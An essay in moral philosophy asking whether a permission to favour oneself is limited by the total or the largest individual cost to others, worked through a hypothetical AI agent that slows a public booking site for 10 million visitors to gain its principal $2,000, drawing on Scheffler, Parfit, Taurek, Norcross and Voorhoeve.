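# Small costs to millions: does the largest individual cost or the total cost limit a permission to favour oneself?

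## What is the question, and what are the possible answers?

Most people think that morality sometimes permits them to put their own interests first, even when they could do more good by serving someone else's. Philosophers disagree about how far this permission extends and what limits it. The disagreement is sharpest when one person gains and a very large number of others each lose almost nothing. One can compare the gain with the total of those losses or with the largest loss to any one person, and the two comparisons can give opposite answers.

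### Case A

Suppose an AI system acts for one person, its *principal*, and can gain that person $2,000 through an act that takes one second from each of 10 million other people. For example, it might send so many requests to a public booking site that every other visitor waits a second longer for a page to load. Nobody loses anything else, and the act breaks no law or promise. This is Case A.

At $18 an hour, one second of a person's time is worth half a cent, which few people would bother to pick up. But 10 million seconds are about 2,778 hours, more than a year of full-time work, and are worth $50,000 at the same rate. The total loss is therefore 25 times the gain, while the gain is 400,000 times the loss to each person who waits. Which ratio determines whether the act is permissible?

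We assume for now that the AI may do for its principal whatever the principal could permissibly do in person. This is open to doubt, since a delegate has no interests of its own at stake, but it keeps the question about costs separate from the question about delegates. We also assume that the AI causes the loss of seconds rather than merely failing to prevent it. That difference matters on many moral views, but the formulas below ignore it.

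### The basic terms

A *self-favouring permission* is a moral permission to give one's own interests more weight than an impartial view would, where an impartial view counts everyone's gains and losses equally. The standard example is an evening of television. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* points out that if morality always requires the best outcome, watching television is wrong when the viewer could do more good by volunteering at a food bank, and volunteering there is wrong when delivering medical aid abroad would do even more good. A self-favouring permission allows the viewer to stay at home but does not require it, so going to the food bank is still permissible and admirable.

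The permission is often called an *agent-centred prerogative*, Scheffler's (1994) term in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* for a rule that lets each agent give his own interests more weight by some fixed proportion. Hardly anyone thinks that the permission is unlimited. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, suggested that a person could perhaps save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, but that he ought to save the stranger rather than his own umbrella. The limit is at least easy to picture in these examples, because they set one person against one other. In Case A, 10 million people would each lose something worth much less than an umbrella.

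*Aggregation* means adding up gains or losses across different people to decide what is right. On a fully aggregative view, 10 million equal losses matter 10 million times as much as one of them, so enough tiny losses can outweigh any single gain, however large.

*Pairwise comparison* weighs one person's stake against another's, one pair at a time, without adding stakes together. In Case A, this means comparing $2,000 with half a cent 10 million times, and the principal has more at stake each time.

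*Contractualism* here means T. M. Scanlon's view that an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, people can object to a principle only on their own behalf, so people with lesser complaints cannot combine them against one person with a weightier one. This makes contractualism the best-known view that uses pairwise comparison, although its defenders disagree about whether it can do without aggregation altogether.

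### Three limits on the permission

The principal gains *b*, and each of the other people bears a cost *c*. Three competing rules set different limits on the permission to favour oneself.

- **Total-cost limit.** The act is permissible only if the sum of all the *c* is at most *M* × *b*. The *multiplier*, *M*, is the number of units of cost to others that one may accept for one unit of gain to oneself.
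- **Largest-cost limit.** The act is permissible only if no single *c* exceeds *K* × *b*, where *K* is 1 or more. How many people bear a cost makes no difference.
- **Relevance limit.** Only costs of at least *r* × *b* go into the sum, and the act is permissible only if that sum is at most *M* × *b*. Anything smaller counts for nothing, whatever the number of people who bear it.

To illustrate, let *M* be 10, *K* be 1 and *r* be 1/100. With a gain of $2,000, the total-cost limit allows up to $20,000 of cost to others. Case A involves $50,000, so this limit forbids the act. The largest-cost limit allows a cost of up to $2,000 to any individual. Half a cent is far below that, so this limit permits the act. The relevance limit counts only costs of at least $20. None of the 10 million costs is that large, so the sum is zero and the act is permissible.

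The total-cost limit does not object to small costs as such. It permits the same act when fewer people wait. If *n* people each lose *c*, the limit is reached when *n* × *c* equals *M* × *b*, that is, when

*n* = (*M* × *b*) / *c* = (10 × $2,000) / $0.005 = 4,000,000.

So the AI may take one second from each of 4 million people, but the act becomes wrong if it takes a second from one more. Some readers will find this cutoff odd, because the additional person loses half a cent, just like everyone else. Others will find it odder that the other two limits would allow the AI to take a second from every person alive.

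Changing who bears the cost shows more clearly what each rule responds to. The principal gains $2,000 in every row below.

| Who bears the cost | Total-cost limit (*M* = 10) | Largest-cost limit (*K* = 1) | Relevance limit (*M* = 10, *r* = 1/100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million people lose half a cent each (Case A) | Forbids: $50,000 is over $20,000 | Permits: half a cent is under $2,000 | Permits: no cost reaches $20 |
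| 2,500 people lose $20 each | Forbids: $50,000 is over $20,000 | Permits: $20 is under $2,000 | Forbids: every cost counts, and they sum to $50,000 |
| One person loses $50,000 | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| One person loses $5,000 | Permits: $5,000 is under $20,000 | Forbids: $5,000 is over $2,000 | Permits: the cost counts, but is under $20,000 |

The first three rows all contain $50,000 of loss. The total-cost limit treats them alike because it depends only on the sum. The largest-cost limit rules out the act only when one person bears the whole loss. The relevance limit gives the same answer as the largest-cost limit in the first row and the same answer as the total-cost limit in the second, although those rows differ only in that the loss is divided among fewer people, who lose $20 each instead of half a cent.

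In the last row, the largest-cost limit is the strict one because *K* is set at 1. A person may then never gain $2,000 at a cost of $2,001 to somebody else, so the limit leaves no permission to favour oneself in a dispute between two people. A defender of the largest-cost limit who wants to keep that permission can raise *K* to 10, and then all three limits agree whenever a single other person bears the cost. In Case A, half a cent satisfies the limit whether *K* is 1 or 10.

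The total-cost and largest-cost limits are also, in effect, extreme cases of the relevance limit. If *r* is zero, every cost counts, so the relevance limit becomes the total-cost limit. If *r* is larger than *M*, any cost big enough to count is already too big to permit on its own, so the relevance limit becomes in effect a largest-cost limit. The more interesting versions set *r* between zero and *M*.

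### Where the relevance limit comes from

The first two limits have an obvious rationale in aggregation and pairwise comparison. The third needs more introduction because it can look like a compromise made up to get the right answers. It adapts a family of views about rescue called *limited aggregation*, on which some lesser claims add up against a greater one but trivial claims never do.

Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, presents the idea through two choices facing the manager of a public health system. In both, the manager can save one young adult from dying of appendicitis. The alternative is to prevent some number of young adults from becoming paraplegic in the first choice, and to spare some number of people a mild, day-long headache in the second. Voorhoeve thinks that a large enough number of paraplegias should take priority over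 the one death, but that no number of headaches should. Under his principle, the manager discards every claim that is too weak relative to the strongest claim competing with it, then satisfies the greatest strength-weighted sum of the remaining claims.

Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people, in which 63.9 per cent shared both of his judgments. Another 31.2 per cent would not let any number of cases of either ailment outweigh the death, and 4.1 per cent would let enough cases of either ailment outweigh it, as a fully aggregative view does. The respondents were mostly philosophy students at the London School of Economics and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, and Voorhoeve grants that people with an interest in aggregation were probably overrepresented. The survey is therefore weaker evidence of what the public thinks than of the view's appeal beyond the few philosophers who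 defend it in print.

Unlike the health manager, who has nothing personally at stake in choosing whom to help, the principal in Case A stands to gain. The relevance limit above therefore takes Voorhoeve's way of deciding which costs count and adds a permission to favour oneself, in the form of a multiplier that his own principle does not need. Someone could accept his answers about headaches and still doubt that the same way of deciding which costs count should apply when it favours a person who gains $2,000.

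### What the numbers stand for

Nobody has shown that 10, 1 and 1/100 are the right values, and the definitions don't depend on them. The 10 for *M* comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral demands, which illustrates Scheffler's view by letting an agent give his own interests up to ten times the weight of other people's. Scheffler left open how much extra weight is permitted, and remarked that the question is neither neat nor simple.

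There is some reason to think that *r* should be higher than 1/100. Voorhoeve counts a person's claim as relevant if that person, showing as much concern for himself as morality allows, could put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. If morality allows him to give his own interests ten times the weight of a stranger's, he may rank his own loss level with a stranger's $2,000 gain only if the loss is at least $200. On that reasoning *r* is 1/*M*, or 1/10, and the threshold in Case A rises from $20 to $200. The verdict on half a cent would not change, but the 2,500 people who lose $20 each would no longer be counted in the sum, so the second row of the table would change from "forbids" to "permits".

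The dollars are also a stand-in. The three limits compare welfare, or how well people's lives go, and a dollar generally does more for a poor person than for a rich one. If a dollar matters three times as much to the principal as to a typical person who waits, the total loss falls from 25 times the gain to a little over 8 times, and the total-cost limit now permits Case A. If a dollar instead matters five times as much to the people who wait, the total-cost limit is reached at 800,000 people rather than 4 million. Neither change comes close to affecting the other two limits, because five times half a cent is only two and a half cents.

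Valuing time at a flat rate also assumes that a second is worth 1/3,600 of an hour. This is doubtful, since a person can do a lot with a free hour but very little with a free second. Case A is set up so that each person loses something, however small, because otherwise the question of how to count such losses would not arise.

### How large should the multiplier be?

The choice between the three limits is separate from the choice of *M*, though the two are easy to confuse. Someone might think the AI may go ahead in Case A only because they find a multiplier of 10 too strict. The size of *M* does matter a lot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on demands notes that a view letting people prefer one unit of good for themselves to two for others is still very demanding, while one letting them prefer it to 100 is much less so. In Case A, a multiplier of 2 puts the limit at 800,000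 people, a multiplier of 100 puts it at 40 million, and any multiplier of 25 or more permits the act.

The same entry also describes views on which *M* rises with what the agent stands to lose. A person might have to put up with a headache once the benefit to others is five times as great, but be free to refuse the loss of his legs until the benefit is twenty or thirty times as great. For a gain of $2,000, *M* would presumably be towards the low end of that range.

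But a larger multiplier only raises the number of people at which the total-cost limit forbids the act. To let the AI take one second from each of 8 billion people, *M* would have to be 20,000, and a person with that multiplier could also gain $2,000 by an act that costs one other person $40 million, which hardly anyone would accept. So those who think the act is permissible however many people wait need a reason other than a large *M*, and the largest-cost and relevance limits are two attempts to supply one. People who agree entirely about how far one person may favour himself over one other can still disagree about Case A, because they disagree about whether the costs to the 10 million add up.

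Philosophers have not settled how the two questions fit together. In *The Rules of Rescue*, Theron Pummer tries to keep the view that numbers matter in deciding whom to save while rejecting unrestricted aggregation. Some reasons require people to help, and others permit them to act otherwise. *Aggregation and Permitting Reasons* (2025), a critical commentary on the book, concludes that reconciling the permitting reasons with partial aggregation of the requiring reasons is a bigger task than Pummer suggests.

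## Why should the total cost limit what one may do for oneself?

A total-cost limit makes most sense if morality starts from an impartial comparison of outcomes and a permission to favour oneself is a departure from it. If that comparison adds up everyone's losses, the obvious way to measure the size of the departure is to add them up too. Scheffler gave this idea its best-known form.

### Scheffler's formula

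Scheffler starts from consequentialism, here the view that everyone must always bring about the best available outcome, judged from an impersonal standpoint. He loosens this requirement with a permission that depends on two quantities, which he calls the degree of inferiority and the degree of sacrifice. The inferiority is how much worse the chosen outcome is than a better one the agent could have brought about. The sacrifice is how much the agent would have to give up to bring about the better one. The agent may choose the worse outcome as long as its inferiority does not exceed the sacrifice by more than a set proportion.

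The inferiority is smaller than the loss to other people, because the agent's own gain counts in the impersonal ranking too. If others lose *C* in total and the agent gains *b*, the outcome is worse by *C* − *b*. The agent's sacrifice in giving up the act would be *b*. Let *k* be the largest permitted ratio of inferiority to sacrifice. The act is then permissible when

*C* − *b* ≤ *k* × *b*, that is, when *C* ≤ (*k* + 1) × *b*.

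This is the total-cost limit with *M* equal to *k* + 1. A multiplier of 10 therefore allows an outcome to be worse by up to nine times the agent's sacrifice. In Case A the outcome is worse by $48,000, 24 times the $2,000 the principal would give up. If *k* is zero, the permission disappears, and the agent may take the gain only when others lose no more than he gets.

Unlike the simple formula, Scheffler's version requires the chosen outcome to pass the test against every better outcome the agent could have produced, of which doing nothing is only one. Suppose that only 3 million people would wait in Case A, losing $15,000 in total, which is within the $20,000 limit. Suppose also that the AI could space out its requests so that only 1 million people wait, and that the principal would still gain $1,900. Compared with spacing out the requests, the original method brings the principal an extra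 $100 and costs other people an extra $10,000. The extra cost is 100 times the extra gain, so with a multiplier of 10 the original method is wrong.

Lazar (2019), in *Accommodating Options*, makes the same kind of comparison without a fixed ratio. On his view, an act is permissible if no morally better act has "reasonable marginal costs to the agent" (he adds a further clause to let people sacrifice their own interests). He imagines a person outside a burning building that has ten strangers inside. Going through door A saves one stranger at no cost to the rescuer. Door B saves that stranger and three others but bruises the rescuer, and door C saves all ten but leaves the rescuer with third-degree burns over the whole body. Lazar judges that door B is the least the rescuer may do. Door A would be permissible if the only alternative were staying outside, but when door B is available, avoiding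 a few bruises doesn't justify leaving three more people inside.

### Where the sum comes from

The reason to add up costs comes from the impersonal ranking of outcomes that the permission lets people depart from, not from the permission itself. Classical utilitarianism ranks outcomes by total satisfaction minus total dissatisfaction, so on that view 10 million lost seconds make an outcome worse by 10 million times as much as one lost second does.

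Scheffler's formula needs a ranking that measures how much worse one outcome is than another, but he defines consequentialism broadly enough that this measure need not be a sum. If someone ranked outcomes by the largest loss anyone suffered, the same formula would give something close to the largest-cost limit. The case for the total-cost limit therefore depends on whether the right impersonal ranking adds up tiny losses to different people. John Taurek denied that losses to different people add up at all, and Parfit wrote *Innumerate Ethics* in reply.

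Case A gives some reason to add up the individual costs. Each of the 10 million visitors could pay the principal a fiftieth of a cent to leave the booking site alone. The principal would receive $2,000, the same amount the AI would have gained him, and every visitor would be better off by almost half a cent. This arrangement would leave nobody worse off, and it is possible only because the visitors' total loss is larger than the principal's gain. But nobody will actually make these payments. A defender of the largest-cost limit can also agree that the act is wasteful but deny that wasting other people's seconds wrongs any of them.

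### Does the rationale support a limit on the total?

Scheffler justifies the permission to favour oneself by what he calls the independence of the personal point of view. People care more about their own projects because the projects are theirs, and not only in proportion to the projects' importance in the world as a whole. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the argument, an adequate moral view should reflect this fact by letting people act on it to some extent.

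Scheffler's permission lets people pursue their projects even when the world would be better if they did not. Consequentialists often point out that people know their own needs best and will therefore do more good by looking after themselves than by looking after strangers, but Scheffler's permission does not depend on any such benefit.

Scheffler also rejects a permission that works by time, which might require a person to produce the best outcomes half the time and allow anything during the other half. He objects that this would split each person into a perfect consequentialist and a perfect egoist, and would not restrain the egoist. He concludes that a good permission should let people fit their values and actions together over a whole life, and should also restrict the projects it protects.

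A total-cost limit satisfies both conditions, but so does a largest-cost limit. Under a largest-cost limit, people would be permitted to pursue their own projects on any day, but not to ruin somebody for a small gain. The independence of the personal point of view supports having a permission, and the worry about the unrestrained egoist supports limiting it. Neither consideration shows whether the limit should depend on the total cost.

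A defender of the total can also argue that Scheffler's theory is supposed to find room for both the personal and the impersonal standpoint. Under a largest-cost limit, the AI could take one second from each of 8 billion people for the sake of $2,000. A ranking that adds losses would put the total at $40 million, but that total would not affect what the AI may do. Someone who accepts such a ranking could reasonably complain that the theory ignores the impersonal standpoint in the cases that are worst from that standpoint. This is a good argument against combining an additive ranking with a largest-cost limit, but it has no force against someone who thinks the ranking should not add such losses.

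Other justifications for the permission also leave open whether the total cost limits it. The encyclopedia describes several, including the idea that our bodies, time and resources would not really be ours if we had to give them up whenever others would benefit slightly more. That idea easily defends spending an evening watching television, but it does not easily defend Case A, where the AI spends other people's time. Another justification is that people are ends in themselves, and would matter only as means to the general good if they always had to promote it. Shelly Kagan doubts that arguments like these independently support the permission, and suspects that they restate it in grander terms.

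### Permissions that have a weight

Scheffler's permission lets agents give their own interests extra weight when they compare outcomes. The encyclopedia attributes another version to Thomas Hurka and Esther Shubert (2012) and to Pummer, among others. On their view, the permission to promote one's own good is a separate consideration, weighed against the duty to promote the good. The agent may act either way if the permission outweighs the duty, but must do what is impartially best if the duty outweighs the permission. If a unit of the agent's own good adds ten times as much weight to the permission as a unit of someone else's good adds to the duty, this version gives the same results as Scheffler's formula with a multiplier of 10.

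It matters that the principal has a permission to favour himself rather than a stronger reason to do so. Suppose that he instead had a *reason* to gain $2,000 that was ten times as strong as his reason to spare others a loss of the same size. If taking the money would cost other people $15,000 in total, his reason to take it would be stronger, and it would be a mistake for him to give it up. He would be free to choose only if the total cost were exactly $20,000, because only then would the two reasons balance. Parfit's later work avoids this result by arguing that such reasons cannot be compared precisely, so that over some range neither is stronger. A permission avoids it more simply, because the principal may choose not to use it.

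Separating the permission from the duty also allows either to change without the other. The weight of the permission might rise faster than the agent's gain, so that the multiplier grows with the stakes. Mulgan (1997), in *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory*, likewise replaces Scheffler's fixed proportion with a less regular relationship between values, costs and reasons. Or the strength of the duty might depend on something other than the sum of what everyone stands to lose. A weighted permission is therefore compatible with all three limits, and it supports the total-cost limit only if the strength of the duty depends on the sum of small losses.

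### Can enough headaches be worse than a death?

The best-known argument that losses add up, however small they are, comes from Norcross's *Comparing Harms* (1997). Many people find it obvious that one premature death is worse than any number of fairly minor headaches. Norcross argues that they cannot keep this belief without giving up something that looks more secure.

1. Some misfortunes are worse than a mild headache and yet less bad than a large enough number of mild headaches. A mildly sprained ankle is an example. It would be very odd to prefer that billions of people have headaches so that one person can avoid a sprain.
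2. The same is true one level up. A broken ankle is worse than a sprained one, but enough sprains are worse than one broken ankle.
3. We can continue upwards through worse and worse injuries until we reach one, perhaps some kind of mutilation, that is worse than a death if enough people suffer it.
4. "Worse than" is transitive. If X is worse than Y, and Y is worse than Z, then X is worse than Z.
5. Some finite number of mild headaches is therefore worse than one death.

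Norcross also gives a shorter chain, in which ten billion mild headaches are worse than a million broken legs, and a million broken legs are worse than one death. To apply the argument to Case A, one would add the claim that enough one-second delays are worse than one mild headache.

He also concludes that it is permissible to kill an innocent person if this would prevent enough headaches. This follows for a consequentialist, but someone who believes in *constraints*, or duties not to treat people in certain ways even for the sake of a better outcome, can accept the ranking and still forbid the killing. They can also accept the total-cost limit, because it depends only on the ranking.

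The argument works only if the chain of misfortunes reaches death in a finite number of steps. Even if enough cases of each misfortune can outweigh one case of a slightly worse one, the increases in severity might keep shrinking so that the chain never reaches death. Norcross names real injuries, which makes this less of a worry, but he does not list every step.

We also learn very little from the chain about how many headaches it would take. If there were ten links, and each required a thousand cases of the lesser misfortune to outweigh one case of the greater, the total would be 10^30 headaches. The total-cost limit involves a much stronger claim, that losses count in strict proportion to their size and number. In Case A this proportionality comes from the price put on people's time. Somebody could accept every step of Norcross's argument and still think that 10 million seconds are worth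 far less than $50,000.

### Ways of resisting the chain

The most direct reply is to deny a link in the chain, most naturally the one involving death, since death may be so bad that no number of lesser misfortunes could be worse. Norcross answers that one person's death would then be worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe, and he doubts that anyone who has thought about it believes this. He finds it even less plausible to deny a link lower down the chain, because some injury short of death would then be worse than any number of slightly milder ones.

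One could also reject the extended chain at its lowest step, by denying that a one-second delay is a loss at all. Norcross discusses a related case, Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. He receives $10,000 each time he turns the dial up one setting, and he cannot feel the difference between adjacent settings. After 1,000 increases he is in such pain that he would give back all the money to return to zero. Norcross argues that some of the increases must have made him worse off, whether or not he could tell at the time, since he was not screaming at the start and is screaming at the end.

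Norcross's argument works because all the increases fall on one man. In Case A no visitor ever waits for more than a second, so nobody ends up screaming, and the argument gives no reason to think that any visitor is worse off. But by stipulation, each visitor in Case A loses something. A reader who cannot believe this is objecting to the example, and could still accept the total-cost limit for real losses.

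Norcross thinks that consequentialists get the wrong results if they treat a death and a large number of headaches as *incomparable*, meaning that neither is worse and they are not equally bad. If an act is permissible only when it is at least as good as every alternative, then it is wrong to kill the person and also wrong to let the headaches continue. If an act is permissible whenever no alternative is better, then both are permissible. Scheffler's formula would not help, because it compares the agent's sacrifice with how much worse one outcome is than another, and here neither outcome would be worse.

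#### Is "worse than" transitive?

Larry Temkin rejects the fourth step. His argument, which builds on an example of Stuart Rachels's, doesn't depend on adding up losses across people, because it compares very long lives that one person might live. The lives are equally long. The first contains two years of excruciating torture, the second four years of slightly less intense pain, the third eight years of slightly milder pain still, and so on. Each life seems worse than the one before, because the pain is almost as bad and lasts twice as long. After 24 steps the pain is no worse than that of a hangnail, but it lasts for more than 32 million years. Temkin thinks the life with the torture is worse than the life with the hangnail. If he is right about every comparison, "worse than" is not transitive, and Norcross's chain does not show that enough headaches are worse than a death.

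Norcross replies that nobody can trust their intuitions about 32 million years. Two years of torture in a life that long is proportionally the same as 2.6 minutes in an 80-year life. Temkin suggests that far fewer steps might be enough. It takes only twelve small steps to get from red to violet, and twelve doublings of two years come to 8,192 years. Norcross answers that neither end of the colour range is better than the other, so the comparison cannot show whether steps that large between pains would still leave each life clearly worse than the last.

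He also attacks Temkin's explanation of why the torture is worse. Temkin proposes a scale on which two years of torture might score 7 for badness, while a hangnail could never score more than 1, however long it lasted. But each life in the sequence is supposed to be worse than the one before. The scores would have to start at 7, rise at every step and still finish no higher than 1, which is impossible.

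This is a strong objection to the scale. It is a weaker objection to intransitivity, because someone who denies that "worse than" is transitive has no reason to accept that each life has one fixed score, whatever we compare it with. The better reason for keeping transitivity is that, without it, a consequentialist may have to say that every available choice is wrong. Norcross imagines a runaway trolley whose driver must choose between one death, a million broken legs and ten billion mild headaches. Suppose the broken legs are worse than the death and the headaches are worse than the broken legs, but the death is worse than the headaches. Whichever the driver chooses, another option would have been better, so a consequentialist must say that he acts wrongly. A permission to favour himself would not help, since he has nothing of his own at stake.

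Few people would accept that result just to avoid a surprising conclusion about headaches. There are more promising ways to resist the chain, such as saying that whether a claim counts depends on what else is at stake in the choice. That is a claim about what people ought to do, and it leaves open which outcome is worse.

### Lives and convenience

Norcross also tries to make his conclusion about headaches seem less strange by comparing it with our views on speed limits. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would almost certainly save many lives each year, but it would inconvenience a great many drivers. Most people do not think the government is morally obliged to impose it. Anyone who does think so would have to say what is wrong with a limit of 40 or 30, or with abolishing private cars. Most of us therefore seem to accept that enough convenience can outweigh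 some deaths, and Norcross challenges the reader to explain why enough headaches could not.

Norcross considers eight possible differences. One is that nobody can say which people a higher speed limit has killed, but he thinks this is irrelevant. If a governor wanted to kill the last few survivors of a disaster in New York, dropping a hydrogen bomb on the city without knowing who they were would be no better than finding out their names before killing them. Other suggestions are that the victims voted for the system, benefited from it, or chose to take the risk. Norcross replies that some victims are children or pedestrians, and that others never go near a road and die from the air pollution that faster driving causes.

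The government also does not kill anyone by leaving the speed limit alone, or intend anyone to die. Norcross responds with the case of Fred, who has the only cure for an outbreak of headaches in a nearby town. Fred has to catch a particular train to deliver it before the headaches begin, and on his way to the station he sees a baby drowning in a pond. Saving the baby would be easy but would make him miss the train. If he hurries past, he neither kills the baby nor intends its death. Most people would still be appalled, and just as appalled if they learned that the town was large. So the difference between killing and letting die cannot explain why the headaches seem unable to outweigh a life.

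Norcross deals with these differences mostly one at a time, which leaves a gap. Most people who face a slightly higher risk from faster traffic also get home sooner because of it. Such a policy might be acceptable to nearly everyone beforehand, even though it will turn out very badly for a few. Nobody could offer the baby that justification. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, tries to close the gap by arguing directly from risks. One of his premises is that it is better for one person to die than for 5 million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, which would kill five of them on average. If running that risk is in turn better than having a day-long headache, then 5 million such headaches are worse than a death. The argument depends on the assumption that a small risk to each of many people can substitute for a certain death.

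The speed limit at least shifts the burden of proof onto those who deny that the total cost limits the self-favouring permission. People who accept the speed limit allow many small conveniences together to outweigh a life, so it would be surprising if many small inconveniences could not together outweigh $2,000.

### May one save one's own life?

The strongest objection to the total-cost limit arises when the gain is much larger. Suppose the principal will die unless the AI does something that makes a vast number of people wait one second each. If the total-cost limit is correct, it becomes wrong for the AI to save him once enough people would have to wait.

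To calculate the number, let the principal's life be worth $10 million. With a multiplier of 10 and delays worth half a cent each, the limit is

*n* = (10 × $10,000,000) / $0.005 = 20 billion.

This is more than twice the number of people alive, so the AI may take a second from everyone. If saving the principal took three seconds from each of 8 billion people, the total would be worth $120 million, which is over the limit of $100 million, and the AI would have to let the principal die. The table shows how the result changes with the multiplier.

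| Multiplier (*M*) | One-second delays needed to reach the limit | The same total, shared among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no self-favouring permission) | 2 billion | A quarter of a second each |
| 10 | 20 billion | 2.5 seconds each |
| 30 | 60 billion | 7.5 seconds each |
| 100 | 200 billion | 25 seconds each |

These figures do not depend entirely on putting a price on a life. A person with 40 years left to live has about 1.26 billion seconds. If waiting for a second were as bad as losing a second of life, a multiplier of 10 would put the limit at 12.6 billion one-second delays. Waiting is presumably less bad, because the person who waits is still alive, so the limit should be higher.

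Some defenders of the total-cost limit would accept the result. The limit still permits ordinary rescues, since an ambulance that holds up 1,000 drivers for a minute costs them only about $300 in total. Twenty billion seconds, by contrast, are about 634 years, and people easily make mistakes about numbers this large. Defenders can also argue from what the limit implies about deaths. With a multiplier of 10, a person may not save himself if eleven strangers would die. (He may if only ten would die, and Kagan objects that the formula permits this even when he would have to kill them.) If 20 billion delays are as bad as ten deaths, it is hard to see why he should be allowed to cause many more delays than that to survive.

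The "if" is the weak point in this defence. Ten deaths destroy everything that ten people had to look forward to, whereas everybody carries on with their day after 20 billion one-second delays. Someone who finds the verdict absurd may understand how many people are involved and still think that no number of such delays is as bad as a death. The defender then has to rely on the chain argument, which shows at most that some number of delays would be enough, not that 20 billion is.

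Raising the multiplier for larger stakes does not remove the problem. Even if people may give their own lives thirty times the usual weight, the limit only rises from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds for each person alive.

A more drastic answer is that some sacrifices are so great that morality can never require them. Scheffler raises this possibility in a note and leaves it open, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of being tortured to death to save many lives. If dying is such a sacrifice, the principal may save himself however many people have to wait. But he may then also save himself when a million other people will die as a result, because his own sacrifice is the same in both cases. Many people would say that he must give up his life to prevent a million deaths but need not give it up to spare any number of people a second's wait. An exemption based only on the size of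 his own sacrifice cannot support both judgments.

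## Why might only the largest cost to any one person count?

If *K* is 1, the largest-cost limit lets the principal save his own life whether everyone else would lose a second or a million people would die, because no other person would lose more than he stands to lose. A defender of this limit needs a reason to consider losses one person at a time, and it must be strong enough to make saving himself acceptable even when a million people would die.

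### David's drug

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, imagines having a small supply of a drug that six people will die without. One of them, David, needs all of it, while each of the other five needs only a fifth. Most people think Taurek ought to save the five. He denies that he has this duty, and one of his arguments starts from what David may do.

1. Suppose the drug belongs to David. He may take it himself, although five strangers will then die.
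2. If a person may spare himself a loss rather than spare somebody else a loss, then anyone else may make the same choice on his behalf, unless a special obligation such as a promise stands in the way.
3. So if the drug belongs to a third party, that person may give it to David and let the five die.
4. The third party therefore has no duty to save the five just because there are more of them.

Taurek defends the first premise by imagining an attempt to persuade David to give up his drug. If we tell David that five deaths are worse than one, he can ask for whom they are worse. He does not expect any of the five to die for him and cannot see why they should expect him to die for them. Taurek adds that the five have no claim on David's property and would be murderers if they took it by force.

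Taurek accepts what follows from the second premise. Suppose that B can save either his own arm or a stranger's life. Taurek thinks B may save his arm, so he also thinks a bystander may save B's arm and let the stranger die, even though the bystander would lose nothing either way. He suspects that people who reject this conclusion about the bystander believe that B ought to give up the arm, but are reluctant to demand it of him when they doubt that they could do it themselves.

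Parfit rejects the second premise. He says that David's permission is *agent-relative*, meaning here that it is a permission to save himself. Anyone else who gave David the drug would not be saving himself, so nobody else gets a permission from this source. Taurek also thinks a person may spare himself a minor pain rather than relieve a stranger's agony. Parfit points out that, given the second premise, a bystander who could help either of two strangers at no cost may then relieve one's minor pain and leave the other in agony. Parfit knows of nobody else who accepts this, and he notes that Taurek gives no argument against agent-relative permissions.

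Taurek also thinks he could give the drug to David if he knew and liked him, and that merely liking someone is too weak a reason to override a duty to save five lives. He infers that there is no such duty. Parfit replies that if David is only an acquaintance, we can conclude that it is wrong to prefer him. But if David is someone we love, Parfit says, his death would be a terrible loss to us, and a loss that large may well affect what morality can require.

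Parfit has the stronger argument here. His reply also casts doubt on the assumption that the AI in Case A may do whatever its principal could permissibly do. Taurek's second premise would have justified the same assumption about any stranger. Without that premise, the AI's permission needs another basis, such as a request from the principal to act for him.

### If the five become millions

Parfit does not dispute that David may keep his own drug, but he does not consider whether David could still keep it if it would save a million people. The term "agent-relative" describes who has a permission, but not how far it extends. Two people could agree that only David may favour David, but disagree about whether he would have to hand over the drug if it would save enough strangers.

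A case with five strangers doesn't distinguish the two limits, because David may also keep his drug under the total-cost limit with a multiplier of 10. The limits disagree only when more than ten strangers would die. David may still keep the drug in those cases under the largest-cost limit with *K* at 1, because each stranger loses one life, the same as David would.

One of Parfit's remarks could support either limit. He suggests that we can prefer the worse of two outcomes without being morally deficient if the better one would require too great a sacrifice from us. If "too great" depends only on what David would lose, the number of strangers makes no difference. But if it also depends on what the sacrifice would achieve, saving a million lives might justify asking David for a sacrifice that saving five would not.

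Taurek would toss a coin between saving one stranger and saving fifty, to give each person an equal chance, and he cannot see why adding more people should change anything. He imagines asking someone to undergo a severe pain so that a stranger can avoid a milder one. The stranger cannot give her a good reason to agree, and neither can a second or a hundredth stranger who would also avoid a milder pain. Many minor headaches, he says, do not add up to anyone's having a migraine. He concludes that there is no good reason to ask her to suffer for the group.

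Parfit accepts that no one feels the sum of different people's pains, but answers that this is irrelevant. People who add up suffering claim only that fifty headaches might together be as bad as a migraine, not that they are one. A single person could sensibly prefer one migraine to fifty headaches, and Taurek says nothing against adding up pains within one life. If a sum of pain had to be felt by one person to matter, we might as well require that person to feel it all at one time. Then even the most intense pain would hardly matter, provided it was short enough.

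This convincingly defends the idea that suffering has a total, but it does not follow that David must give up his drug once the total is large enough. Parfit himself describes a view on which it is worse if a million people suffer than if one person does, but we ought still to prevent one very great harm rather than any number of much smaller ones. The reason is that the urgency of people's claims does not always match the badness of outcomes. On this view, numbers still count when the harms are equal.

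That view differs from the largest-cost limit because it lets equal losses add up. It would suit people who think that, to save his life, the principal may take a second from everyone but may not let a million people die. It is closer to Voorhoeve's middle view, on which losses add up only if they are large enough. A defender of the largest-cost limit has to agree with Taurek that David may keep his drug no matter how many strangers would die.

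### What each person could object to

Scanlon's contractualism gives the largest-cost limit a more promising foundation, because it does not require us to deny that suffering has a total. It lets people object to a principle only on their own behalf, so to decide whether my objection is reasonable, I compare it with other individuals' objections, taken one at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if a principle burdens me but every alternative would burden someone else more, I should withdraw my objection.

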